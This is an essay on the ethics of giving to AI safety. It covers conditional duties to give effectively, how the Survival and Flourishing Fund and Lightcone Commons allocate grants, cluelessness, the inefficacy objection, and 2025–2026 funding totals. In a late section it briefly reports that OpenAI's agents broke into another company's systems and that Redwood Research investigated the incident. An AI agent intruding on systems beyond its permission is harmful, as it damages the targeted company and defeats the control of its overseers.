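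## How far effectiveness binds those who give

Suppose Davis is right that no stranger can demand the donor's $5,000, but the donor decides to give it away anyway. An example from Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) suggests that she isn't free to send it wherever she likes, even though she could have kept it.

A building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, save one child, or save both, but saving either one or both would mean letting the building crush your arms. Most people think you may do nothing, because nobody has to give up their arms for a stranger. But it seems wrong to lose your arms and save only one child. The loss would justify saving neither child, but it doesn't justify saving only one, because saving the other as well would do you no further harm.

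This is a conditional obligation, one that applies only if you do something optional. You don't have to save anyone, but if you do, you have to save both. Theron Pummer defended the same idea about charity in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016). He grants for the sake of argument that a donor may keep her money, but thinks that if she gives it, it is often wrong to choose one charity when another would do more good with the same sum. Unlike the stakes-sensitivity principle, this view applies even when the stakes aren't enormous.

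### Saving one child or saving none

If you may save neither child but must not save only one, it seems that anyone who refuses to save both ought to save neither. That is hard to accept, because a child would die so that you could avoid acting wrongly. The donor faces the same problem. Suppose AI safety work does more good than the hospital, but she is willing to give only to the hospital. The conditional view then seems to imply that she should spend the money on a holiday rather than give it to the hospital.

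Horton answers that whether you may do nothing depends on what you are willing to sacrifice. Someone who is willing to lose her arms to save one child can't give the loss of her arms as a reason to stay outside, so she has to save both. This avoids the odd advice to save neither, but it gives generous people a heavier duty than selfish ones. The donor would lose her permission to keep the $5,000 just by being willing to give it to the hospital.

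Pummer's answer in a 2019 paper seems better. It is wrong to save one child when you could save both, but if you aren't going to save both, you may save one. Duties often have fallbacks like this. A man shouldn't drive home drunk, but if he is going to anyway, he should take the empty road. On this view, a donor who refuses to consider AI safety may still give to the hospital. She does wrong by passing over the better option, but she probably deserves more credit than someone who keeps the money.

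The puzzle matters less for someone with an imperfect duty to help. She may give nothing this year but not every year, so over her lifetime she has to choose between giving effectively and giving ineffectively.

### From the building to the charity

Thomas Sinclair argues in *Are We Conditionally Obligated to be Effective Altruists?* (2018) that the conclusion about the building doesn't extend to charity. The building is an emergency, and if rescue required no sacrifice, you would have to save both children. The sacrifice is your only excuse for not saving them, so once you have made it, you have no excuse for leaving one behind. A donor's freedom to choose may have a different source. On Unruh's view, for example, she may choose the hospital because beneficence never required her to help any particular people, and that is still true when she gives.

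But effectiveness seems to matter outside emergencies too. Suppose you win a competition, and the prize is a donation to whichever of two malaria charities you pick. One would save ten children with the money and the other would save one. You sacrifice nothing either way, and nobody is dying in front of you. Picking the second charity because you like its logo would still be wrong. So Sinclair's contrast is too sharp, at least when the charities meet the same need.

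The two cases also differ in whether anyone loses out. In the building, the better option saves the same child and one more, so it is worse for nobody. When a donor moves her money from one charity to another, the people the first would have helped lose out. John Taurek argued in 1977 that if you can save either one stranger or five others, you aren't obliged to save the five just because there are more of them. Few philosophers agree with him, but Pummer's argument depends on his being wrong, while Horton's verdict on the building does not.

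### Which choices the conditional view removes

The conditional view leaves open how much the donor gives. If she gives $3,000, she has to spend it well, but the view doesn't require the further sacrifice of giving the other $2,000. The view does greatly restrict her choice of recipient and method. If two laboratories do similar research and one would achieve twice as much with her money, she can't choose the other because a friend runs it, unless friendship is a good enough reason.

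Effectiveness could also restrict when she gives. If her $5,000 would do twice as much good next year, she should wait, provided she will actually give it then. Nobody knows how to make this comparison for AI safety. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026) begins with the chance that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI lose most of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted reported an estimate of 10 per cent from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. A crash would shrink many other donors' fortunes, which is a reason to save some money for afterwards. But another person suggested that funding would be worth much less after a crash, perhaps because AI would be advancing more slowly.

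The conditional view applies across causes as well as within them, since it compares only how much good each gift would do. It binds more weakly across causes because the comparison is harder. The donor can say with some confidence that a gift to the best global health charities saves one or two lives, and that the same gift to her local hospital probably saves fewer. For AI safety, the estimates given so far range from 0.4 lives to several thousand, depending on what her money achieves, how long the danger lasts and whether future people count. Until she can narrow that range, she can't say that giving to the hospital is worse than giving to AI safety in the way that saving one child is worse than saving two. The odd result is that the conditional view makes it hard to defend choosing the hospital over bednets, where the evidence is good, but much easier to defend choosing it over AI safety.

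### When a commitment justifies a less effective gift

If one of the children in the building were your own and two strangers were trapped on the other side, you may give up your arms to save your child instead of the strangers. A personal tie can therefore sometimes justify doing less good, but it couldn't justify saving only your child if you could save all three for the same loss.

A donor's tie to a cause is usually weaker than a parent's to a child, but it still matters. If the hospital nursed her father through his last year, giving the money to strangers instead would mean setting aside something she cares about, so it would be a greater sacrifice than giving the same amount to the hospital. It is unclear how much less good this tie allows her to do. It seems enough to justify saving one patient when she could save two people elsewhere, but not when she would certainly save a thousand.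 If she favored the hospital for its handsome lobby, that would justify hardly any reduction in the good she does.

A donor's personal commitment to a cause can't justify funding less effective work within it. A woman whose mother died of breast cancer has a reason to support breast cancer research, but if two laboratories study the same tumours and one is much better at it, her mother's death gives her no reason to fund the worse one. Likewise, donors who care about AI safety because they fear for their children have a reason to prefer whatever protects the children best.

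The researcher has more freedom here than the donor. He might think that policy work reduces the risk more than technical research, but also know that he would be miserable in policy and good at research. The donor can move her money from one organisation to another with almost no sacrifice, while he would have to spend two years in a job he dislikes. The conditional view applies only when the better option requires no greater sacrifice, so he may stay in research. He still may not choose a useless research topic over a useful one that he would enjoy equally.

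### How safety funders choose

A requirement to give effectively has little practical force unless someone can tell which AI safety projects do more good. A malaria charity can count the nets it distributes and, with a well-designed trial, measure its effect on deaths, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a safety project prevented. Lightcone Commons, a platform that helps philanthropists choose grants, says on its website that there are very few reliable ways to tell good grants from bad ones, and even fewer that applicants can't game.

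Funders therefore rely on the judgement of people who know the field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises yearly grant rounds, originally for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has one of the most elaborate methods for doing this. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes how twelve evaluators, called recommenders, worked in three groups, with six in a Main Track and three each in a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track. For every project, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good an extra dollar would do after the project has received a given sum. The first $100,000 might pay for a scientist the project badly needs, and the fifth $100,000 for a nicer office. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how far he wants to follow each one's advice. Software then combines the curves. In effect, the recommenders take turns spending, and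 each puts the next dollar where they think it would do the most good.

This method can fund a project without consensus. Even if eleven recommenders think a project worthless, a twelfth who thinks it the best in the field can give it money from the share that the funder entrusts to them. Another share follows the average of the twelve recommenders' curves, which the method treats as a simulated thirteenth evaluator called the "Synthetic Mean Recommender".

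Lightcone Commons, which Lightcone Infrastructure launched in 2026, adapts the method for many funders. Funders can follow evaluators or choose projects themselves, and when two of them want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If one is giving $300,000 and the other $100,000, the first pays $60,000 towards an $80,000 project and the second pays $20,000. Evaluators don't have to look at every application. They receive 2 per cent of the money that funders entrust to them, so they earn more by being persuasive, whether or not they are right.

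### What the 2026 totals show

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the total recommended in each track, and these totals have differed greatly from its estimates, shown in brackets below. The 2024 figures come from the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the 2026 totals from Manifund, and the 2026 estimates from the fund.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main Track** | $11.8m ($3–10m) | $15.0m ($6–12m) | $13.5m ($10–20m) |
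| **Freedom Track** | $3.3m ($1–3m) | $14.0m ($2–4m) | $31.2m ($2–4m) |
| **Fairness Track** | $2.3m ($1–3m) | $1.8m ($2–4m) | $8.0m ($2–4m) |
| **Synthetic Mean** | $1.7m | $3.6m | $10.4m |

In 2026 the round totaled $63 million, more than twice the top of the estimated range. Dustin Moskovitz had joined Tallinn as a second funder, which may explain part of the increase but not how the money was divided. The estimates implied that the Freedom Track would direct about a seventh of the total, but it directed almost half.

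The size of each track depends heavily on how far the funders choose to trust its recommenders, so the totals don't show a deep disagreement about AI safety in which one school of thought defeated another. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 post by one of the Main Track recommenders, nobody settles the division of money between recommenders until the very end. The estimates were therefore guesses about whom the funders would trust. The track names are also a poor guide to where the money went. In 2025 the Freedom recommenders directed $14 million, but only $1.1 million of the whole round went to applications aimed at freedom alone. The fund says that so many recommenders crossed between tracks that the distinction became less meaningful.

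The figures for single organisations come closer to showing disagreement. In 2025 the Freedom Track recommended about $1 million for the research group PIBBSS, the Main Track $12,000 and the Fairness Track nothing. But a low figure doesn't prove that a recommender thought poorly of the project. If another recommender has already given a project most of what it can use, the next dollar does less good there, and someone who admires the project may sensibly spend elsewhere. Conflicts of interest can also lower a figure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got $1.56 million from the Freedom Track and only $46,000 from the Main Track, but two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, help run the institute and presumably couldn't recommend it.

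The curves also don't always express what the recommenders think. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes an experienced recommender whose curves implied that no applicant could do any good with money beyond $1.7 million. The recommender changed them after the post's author objected. Recommenders also had little time. The fund told them to expect about 30 hours of work and required each to form an opinion on at least 50 of roughly 200 proposals. That allows 36 minutes for each of the 50 and none for the rest, though many recommenders worked much longer. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the blogger thezvi (2026), who has served as a recommender four times, says the process was clearly breaking down under the number of applications, and that a single curve had to reflect many conflicting considerations. The fund's staff replied to *SFF is very suboptimal*, correcting some details, such as a claim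 that recommenders had no way to divide up the work, and promising to collect feedback.

So experts can produce a rough ranking. The critical post's guess is that the fund's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. If that is right, someone who copies the fund does reasonably well, but nobody has measured the grants' results.

Funders also disagree about whether some projects help at all. After problems in the 2026 round, the fund formed a panel of nine outside organisations to give opinions on proposed grants whose balance of good and harm was disputed. Manifund reports that the panel received between 30 and 35 of these. That is a large number for a round that made 115 grants.

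### Not knowing the long-run effects

The worry that a gift might do more harm than good applies to almost everything people do. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendants include Adolf Hitler. The bandit couldn't have known this, and anyone who saves a life today can't know the distant effects either. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

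In many cases the unknown effects give us no reason to prefer one option. Helping an old man across the road will change which people meet and which children they have, but so would leaving him on the kerb, and we have no reason to expect one set of changes to be worse than the other. Hilary Greaves, in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, accepts this reasoning for such cases but thinks others are harder, because we have definite reasons to expect large good effects, definite reasons to expect large bad ones, and no idea how to weigh them.

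It is often hard to tell whether AI safety work has reduced risk. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop a method of training language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. It made the models more obedient and less offensive, but also pleasant enough to sell, which brought in money to build stronger ones. Someone who funded this research ten years ago still could not say with confidence whether it made a catastrophe less likely.

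One reply is that we can foresee some very long-run effects. Extinction would be permanent, so preventing it would have a lasting effect, even if we know little about the year 3000. Greaves and MacAskill emphasize this point. But the reply supports funding or working on a project only if we know that the project reduces the risk of extinction, which is in doubt.

Another reply is that cluelessness is no reason to prefer the hospital, because the hospital also changes who lives and what they do. The donor might decide to ignore the effects she can't foresee and go by the ones she can. That would favour the hospital over more speculative safety research, though not over work that protects people alive now in ways we understand, such as testing a model before its release. But if she believes the unforeseen effects are much larger than the foreseeable ones, it's not obvious that she may ignore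 them.

Mogensen, in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), examines a rule that allows for this sort of ignorance. Under the rule, you may choose any option unless some other option is better on every reasonable view of the probabilities. Here is how it might apply to three projects, with invented scores for the good each would do:

| | If technical research mostly prevents accidents | If it mostly speeds up development |
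|---|---|---|
| **Technical research** | 10 | −5 |
| **Research on verifying treaties** | 4 | 3 |
| **A poor copy of the treaty research** | 1 | 1 |

The technical research is better than the treaty research if it has more than a 57 per cent chance of mostly preventing accidents. If the donor thinks any figure between 40 and 70 per cent is reasonable, she can't rank the two, and the rule allows her to choose either. The poor copy is worse than the original whatever the chance, so the rule doesn't allow her to choose it.

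Mogensen points out that a rule like this may also leave us unable to say that the most effective charities are better than ordinary ones, once we take their indirect effects into account. A duty to choose the better option doesn't require much of someone who can't tell which option is better, so cluelessness could restore much of the latitude that the conditional view removed.

### Whether safety measures make failure worse

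Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raise a more specific doubt in *AI Safety*. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't stop her from falling, but it will help her get higher first, and a fall from higher up could kill her instead of breaking a few bones. So you shouldn't give it to her.

They think AI safety measures may be like the chalk, and their argument has four premises. First, a safety failure will occur, meaning something like an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Second, the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be. Third, if we provide safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails. Fourth, we shouldn't do things we expect to make the world worse. It follows that we shouldn't provide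 the safety measures.

The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments or to checklists for aircraft maintenance, because neither obviously makes the technology more dangerous later. It also isn't an objection to ordinary efforts to limit damage, such as developing an antiviral against a virus that an AI is about to release, unless those efforts encourage faster development.

The premise that a failure is certain depends on how fast safety improves. If the chance of failure stays at 1 per cent a year, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure within a century and a 99 per cent chance within five centuries. But if the chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total chance of failure stays below 2 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so fast, because every safety measure depends on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators.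 They compare safety to darts, where hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, whereas a powerful system can do damage without aiming. And if AI itself helps with safety, its ability to protect may still fall behind its ability to harm for a while, which could be enough for a disaster.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI will ever be perfectly safe, but they don't show that failure is certain. The argument weakens as the chance of permanently avoiding failure grows. Cappelen and colleagues respond that betting on a small chance of success is unwise when failure could be so destructive. That is a judgement about the odds, and people who work on AI safety may reasonably disagree.

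The focus on the *first* failure is also a problem. Cappelen and colleagues themselves give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but you should still save the village. They accept this, but reply that with AI we can't be sure that the later disasters will happen whatever we do. A small early disaster might frighten people into preventing a larger one. That is possible, but it makes the argument depend on how governments would react to 10,000 deaths, which nobody knows. Anyone who withholds a safety measure for this reason is also letting the first victims die as a warning to others, and unlike the climber, those victims didn't choose to take the risk.

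The comparison with chalk fits some safety work better than other work. Research that only makes a model reliable enough to sell is like chalk. Other work is more like handholds fixed to the rock, which help the climber get higher but also let her slow her fall, and Cappelen and colleagues concede that handholds could be a great idea. A treaty that limits the most powerful systems, or a test that leads a company to cancel a release, is like persuading her to come down. It makes AI *less* powerful at the time of any failure, so the third premise is false of it. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has a reason to choose one method of reducing the risk over another, but not a reason to give to the hospital instead.

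### Giving on poor evidence

A donor who can't identify the best project can still avoid bad ones. She needs some evidence, but how much depends on the size of her gift. If she values her time at $50 an hour, ten hours of research costs her $500, so on a $5,000 gift it is worthwhile only if it makes the gift at least a tenth more effective. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025) advises donors to match their research to the amount they are giving, and tells small donors not to let the search for the perfect charity stop them from giving at all. A foundation with $50 million to spend can't justify guessing on these grounds.

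Even a few hours of research may be enough to rule out options that are worse on any reasonable view. For example, a safety project may repeat work that another group has already published, or its only likely product may be something AI companies would be willing to fund. The conditional view is strongest in such cases, because the donor can find a better recipient without knowing how much either one reduces the risk of extinction.

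For the rest, she can rely on people who know more. Lightcone Commons has no strict minimum but, according to Manifund, wants funders who see some real chance of giving at least $50,000 in the coming round. With $5,000, she can give to a pooled fund instead. She can also use the recommendations that the Tallinn-backed Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes for other donors. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* was based on simulations of what its recommenders would have done with more money, such as another $5 million. She still needs some judgement of her own when she follows a fund. The recommenders disagree, many have little time, and some may have ties to the organisations or companies involved, so she should at least find out who chose the grants and what they stood to gain.

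She might also divide the money. A large funder should do this because each project can use only so much before the next dollar achieves less. The donor's $5,000 is too small to reach that point, so if she is confident that one project is best, she should give it everything. If she can't rank two good projects, she may split the gift between them, which lowers the chance that all of it goes to something useless or harmful. But she doesn't have to, and five gifts of $1,000 would make more work for everyone.

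None of this shows that a donor with a real tie to the hospital does wrong by giving there instead of to AI safety. A donor without such a tie who picked the first charity she thought of should look further, and would probably find that bednets do more good. If she chooses AI safety, she fulfils her duty to be effective by giving to a fund she has good reason to trust, even if a better project turns up later.

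The researcher needs more evidence than the donor because he is committing two years, and nobody can make that choice for him by averaging estimates of effectiveness. Before he leaves his job, he should ask people who disagree with one another whether the project would reduce the danger or mainly help companies build faster. Once he is working on the project, he will also learn things that no donor can see. If he finds after six months that the work is not reducing the danger, he should tell his team, and move to another project if nothing changes.

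## What one contribution adds when others also pay

A careful donor can find a good safety project, give it $1,000 and still change nothing. Suppose the project costs $200,000 and can't start until it has all the money. If other people give $150,000, her gift won't get it started, and if they give $250,000, it will start without her. Her gift makes a difference only if the others give at least $199,000 but less than $200,000.

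Philosophers call this the inefficacy objection, and they usually discuss it with examples such as voting or eating meat, where what people do together matters a great deal but one person's choice seems to have no effect. Freiman (2024) imagines a town that will flood unless enough people help build a levee. You know that far too few have turned up, so you would do no good even if you worked on the levee all day.

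### A small chance of completing the project

The standard reply is that a small chance of a large effect can be worth as much as a certain small effect. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) quotes a version by Alastair Norcross about Americans who each eat 25 chickens a year. Norcross supposes that the industry responds only when 10,000 people give up chicken, and then breeds 250,000 fewer birds a year. A person who gives up chicken has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing such a group, so on average she spares 25 birds a year, as many as she would have eaten.

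The same arithmetic works for the safety project if everyone gives $1,000 and the donor, having no idea how many others will give, thinks every number from 0 to 199 is equally likely. She then has a 1 in 200 chance that exactly 199 others have given and her $1,000 completes the funding. On average, her gift adds 1/200 of the project, as it would if the project could be funded in parts.

Budolfson replies that we usually know more than this, and gives the example of Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 next month if he sold more than 18,000. One purchase could therefore trigger 5,000 extra shirts, but anyone who knows his sales would put the chance of being that buyer far below 1 in 5,000. The expected effect of buying a shirt is therefore almost zero rather than one extra shirt. It depends mostly on how far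 the likely total is from the point where something changes.

This can make a large difference to our donor. Suppose 400 other people each decide independently whether to give $1,000. If each has a 50 per cent chance of giving, the expected total is $200,000, which is exactly the target, and her chance of completing the project is about 1 in 25. On average, her $1,000 then buys $8,000 worth of the project. If each has a 40 per cent chance, the total will probably be near $160,000, and her chance falls to about 1 in 60,000. Her $1,000 then buys about $3 worth on average, unless the project returns the money or finds a use for it.

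So neither the reply nor the claim that small gifts do nothing holds as a general rule. A donor can ask how much a project still needs and who else is likely to give. She may also avoid the problem by paying for something small. According to Manifund, BlueDot Impact had made 1,181 "rapid grants" by November 2026, averaging about $3,000 each. The donor's $5,000 would pay for one average grant and most of another.

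### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks a contribution can matter even if it makes no difference by itself. In her main example, taken from Derek Parfit, ten thousand people each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man one extra drop, which he won't notice. If everyone keeps their pint because they think it's useless, the men go on suffering.

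Asker (2023) describes Nefsky's account in *The problem of collective impact*. On this account, an act can help to bring about a result if, when the person acts, the result might fail to happen partly because too few people act, and might happen partly because enough people do. Adding a pint meets both conditions while nobody knows how much water the cart will hold. So does giving to a half-funded safety project, even if the gift turns out not to be decisive.

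Asker argues that the account fails by Nefsky's own standards, partly because it can't provide a strong enough reason in every case where we need one. A more practical limitation for our donor is that the account doesn't show which gift would do the most good. She could also help by giving to the hospital or to a malaria charity, and to compare these options she still has to estimate their effects.

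In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky draws a conclusion about imperfect duties that doesn't depend on this account. She compares Ms Lavish, who drives a gas-guzzling SUV for fun most Sundays, with Ms Green, who hardly ever drives but occasionally takes her old car to the woods for a hike. One of Green's trips can produce the same emissions and pleasure as one of Lavish's. So if expected value determines whether a trip is wrong, either both trips are wrong or neither is. Nefsky thinks the right duty is to keep one's emissions low enough over time, which Lavish violates and Green doesn't.

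Nefsky applies the same idea to famine relief. An agency plans for the size of the whole need and ships food in bulk, so $30 more or less is very unlikely to change what it sends. If so, Nefsky thinks, someone who already gives a large part of her income does no wrong by going to the cinema instead of giving more. She defends latitude on the grounds that a strict duty makes little sense when almost nothing depends on any one gift. Others defend it on the grounds that morality can't demand too much sacrifice, or that a person may choose her own ends. Nefsky's argument gives a donor most freedom when she pays into a large pool and least when her $5,000 would pay for a particular piece of work that nobody else will fund.

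### When a large funder would fill the gap

*Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) describes a second version of the desert case, in which Bill Gates has set up a perfectly reliable machine that will fill whatever space remains in the cart. The men will get all the water they need even if nobody gives a pint. Nefsky thinks people have less reason to contribute in this version, because the outcome no longer depends on their contributions.

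A donor to AI safety can easily be in this position. Suppose she gives $1,000 to the $200,000 project, and Coefficient Giving would pay whatever the project still needs. Her gift almost certainly won't affect whether it happens, but it leaves Coefficient with $1,000 more to spend on its next-best grant. In effect she has funded that grant, which she didn't choose and may never hear of.

When a donor funds a project that Coefficient might have funded anyway, the good she does depends partly on how Coefficient uses the money it saves. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that Coefficient would have filled the gap, and that its next-best grant does 60 per cent as much good per dollar. Each dollar she gives then does 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 times as much good as it seems to. If Coefficient would hold the money instead, the figure is 0.1 until Coefficient spends it.

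*When is inefficacy objectionable*, a 2020 blog post, argues that the strongest reasons for thinking an individual's contribution useless usually apply to the group's as well. That seems right about displacement. If small donors paid the whole $200,000, they would only free the same sum for Coefficient's other grants. So they don't seem to be failing together by not paying it, whereas the people with water would be if they all kept it. Small donors would do better, separately and together, to find work that Coefficient won't pay for.

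Some good organisations still lack money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026), who manages a grantmaking team at Coefficient, gives several reasons. Some organisations want funders other than Coefficient. Some could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Others have grown since their last grant, or are waiting for staff to review them. The writer Scott Alexander had said in the comments that he could name five organisations able to absorb an extra $10 million.

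A funding gap is a good opportunity for a small donor if nobody has had time to look at it, but it is harder to interpret if Coefficient looked and declined. Coefficient might have declined because of a disagreement about strategy, or because it knows something the donor doesn't. She can at least ask the organisation why.

Some large funders reverse the effect by matching other people's gifts. Jaan Tallinn has promised at least $5 million for a prize to encourage AI companies to inspect one another's security. According to Manifund, he will add up to $5 million more, at a rate of $1 for every $2 from other funders. A $1,000 contribution would bring in another $500, though the gain is smaller if Tallinn would otherwise have spent that money on different safety work.

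### Whether it is unfair not to pay

A passenger who jumps the turnstile doesn't slow the train, but the other passengers can still complain that she is travelling at their expense. If not contributing to AI safety is unfair in the same way, a donor has a reason to give that doesn't depend on what her gift achieves. Asker cites Garrett Cullity as a representative of this fairness-based approach, which holds that people are collectively obliged to secure certain benefits and that it is unfair for some not to do their part while others do.

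Unlike the passenger, who chose to board the train, nobody chooses to live in a world with less risk from AI. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people can't put you in their debt just by giving you something you didn't ask for. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and each spend a day entertaining the street. Even if you have enjoyed listening, Nozick thinks you have no duty to take your turn.

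Cullity argued in a 1995 paper on free riding that not having asked for a benefit doesn't always excuse us from paying for it. He accepted that if elves repair the shoes you left outside overnight and then send a bill, you needn't pay, even if the repair was worth the price. Everyone would be worse off if anybody could do us a favour and charge for it. But if someone gains more from a scheme than her share would cost, and objects only to paying, it is unfair of her to leave the costs to others, even if she never asked for the benefit.

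Nearly everybody wants to stay alive, so AI safety work is more like a flood wall than neighbourhood entertainment. Even so, the charge of free riding applies only to some people. A farmer who lives on two dollars a day benefits but can't afford to pay. Someone who thinks that safety research speeds up dangerous development objects to the work itself, not just to paying for it. And no scheme sets each person's share, so someone who hasn't paid may not know that anyone expects her to.

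It is also unclear who could complain of unfairness if the donor kept her money. Even if her $1,000 made no difference to the project, giving it would still make the split somewhat fairer by moving $1,000 of the cost from Coefficient to her. But Dustin Moskovitz, who supplies much of Coefficient's money, has little need for her to take on that cost. Nefsky's more basic objection is that appeals to fairness don't work unless the contribution is useful. If pouring in a pint achieves nothing, keeping it doesn't take advantage of anybody.

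I think fairness adds only a little to the case for voluntary gifts. It would support a modest payment, such as the $60 share estimated earlier, from people who can afford it and agree the work is worthwhile. It wouldn't require anyone to spend two years on research. The fairness argument would be much stronger if a legislature voted to fund AI safety from taxes, because a person who evaded the tax would be like the passenger at the turnstile.

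### How much money there is

The reasoning about displacement and fairness partly depends on how much other people give. Manifund's funder table, last updated on 1 November 2026, lists these amounts in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
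| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |

On these figures, funding will more than triple in a year. The true growth is probably smaller, because there is no 2025 figure for Astralis, which distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Some money is also counted twice, since Coefficient supports BlueDot, which makes its own grants.

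The largest entry, Coefficient's, is the most doubtful. lukeprog expects it to give around $1 billion for AI alone, but according to Manifund's profile of Coefficient, the billion is for catastrophic risks, which include pandemics. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion in 2026 for all purposes, about half of it to global health charities. That leaves about $1 billion for AI, biosecurity, farm animals and everything else. By November, the grants on Coefficient's public lists and three large grants missing from them came to about $527 million, including money that one recipient will get over two years.

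The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate too. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. As of November, it still hadn't published a list of recipients.

Suppose, more cautiously, that Coefficient spends $600 million on AI, the OpenAI Foundation spends $130 million, and Astralis gave $20 million in 2025. The total then a little more than doubles, from $586 million to $1.33 billion. These figures exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

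Much more money may follow. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion in May. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger of Coefficient estimates that the foundation and Anthropic's donors together have perhaps $400 billion in charitable assets. If they spend 10 per cent of that a year, they will give $40 billion.

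The political theorist Rob Reich points out in the same discussion that the wealthy have usually given only 1 or 1.5 per cent a year, which would come to $4 billion to $6 billion. Donors can take a tax deduction when they put money into a donor-advised fund, and can then leave the money there indefinitely. But people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have a reason to spend quickly. These sums cover giving to all causes. If 5 per cent went to AI safety, the field would get $2 billion a year on Berger's assumption, but only $200 million to $300 million on Reich's.

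### What an extra dollar does

More money normally makes each additional dollar less useful, because funders pay for the best projects first. In a simple model, returns are logarithmic, so every doubling of funding does the same amount of good. If total funding is *F*, the good it does is proportional to ln *F*, and the good done by one more dollar is proportional to 1/*F*.

An extra dollar in 2026 is then worth 566/1,852, or about 31 per cent, of what it was worth in 2025. The donor's $5,000 would achieve what roughly $1,500 achieved a year earlier. With the cautious totals, the figure is 44 per cent. If AI fortunes added another $2 billion a year to the $1.85 billion, the figure would fall to about 15 per cent.

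Nobody has shown that returns to safety work are logarithmic. If the value of an extra dollar fell with the square root of funding, it would still be 55 per cent of its 2025 level. If it fell with the square of funding, it would be 9 per cent.

This assumes that the opportunities stay the same, and they may not. Stronger AI systems create new dangers to study and new ways to study them. lukeprog says that dozens of projects still need someone to start them, including specialised outside auditors and technology for checking that countries keep to AI agreements. If the number of good projects doubled while funding rose from $566 million to $1.85 billion, an extra dollar would keep about 61 per cent of its value, and it would keep all of its value if good projects grew as fast as the money.

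Money might also be worth more if it comes from someone independent of AI companies and of Coefficient, but independent funding is growing too. Excluding Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation, the table's total rises from $157 million to $602 million, so by the logarithmic formula an extra independent dollar is worth about a quarter of what it was. Part of that total isn't very independent either, since Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round.

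The donor has no stake in the outcome apart from her few AI shares, but her $5,000 can't make a large organisation independent of its main funder. Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, has a grant of more than $36 million from Coefficient. Her gift would be about one seven-thousandth of that. It could do more for an organisation's independence if it went to a tiny group, or if it were one of several thousand similar gifts.

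### Whether the duty ends or moves to researchers

The donor's duty of beneficence doesn't end when AI safety has more money, because the duty was to help people and plenty of them still need help. The extra money does change her reason to choose AI safety, and how much depends on what she believed before.

On Greaves and MacAskill's illustrative figures, a $5,000 gift saves 5,000 lives in expectation. Even at 31 per cent of its former value, it would save about 1,500, far more than the one or two a donor could save through global health. But on Thorstad's assumption of a constant high risk, the gift was worth two and a half lives, and 31 per cent of that is about 0.8. So the new money gives a donor who expects an immense and secure future little reason to switch to global health, but it could reverse the choice of a donor who thought AI safety was only slightly better than bednets.

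When money is plentiful, the people who can use it well become more valuable. Suppose progress is proportional to the square root of the product of money and the number of skilled people. If funding rose from $566 million to $1.85 billion while the number of people stayed the same, an extra dollar would add only 55 per cent as much progress as before, while an extra person would add 81 per cent more. If the number of people grew just as fast as funding, an extra dollar and an extra person would each add as much as before.

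There is some evidence of a shortage, especially of people who choose grants. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. lukeprog expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in the first year, and says that when a strong candidate declines, the team often hires nobody rather than someone slightly worse. The crop scientist's two years might add only ten weeks of work mainly because the scientist was replaceable, and that reason doesn't apply if there is no runner-up.

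Coefficient was recruiting when lukeprog wrote this, so it had an interest in making the jobs sound important. Some commenters doubted the claim. Marcus Abramovitch, who also makes grants, estimated that there were about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker, which didn't look like a shortage to him. A Coefficient employee replied that the relevant number is how many people *could* work on safety if someone found and funded them.

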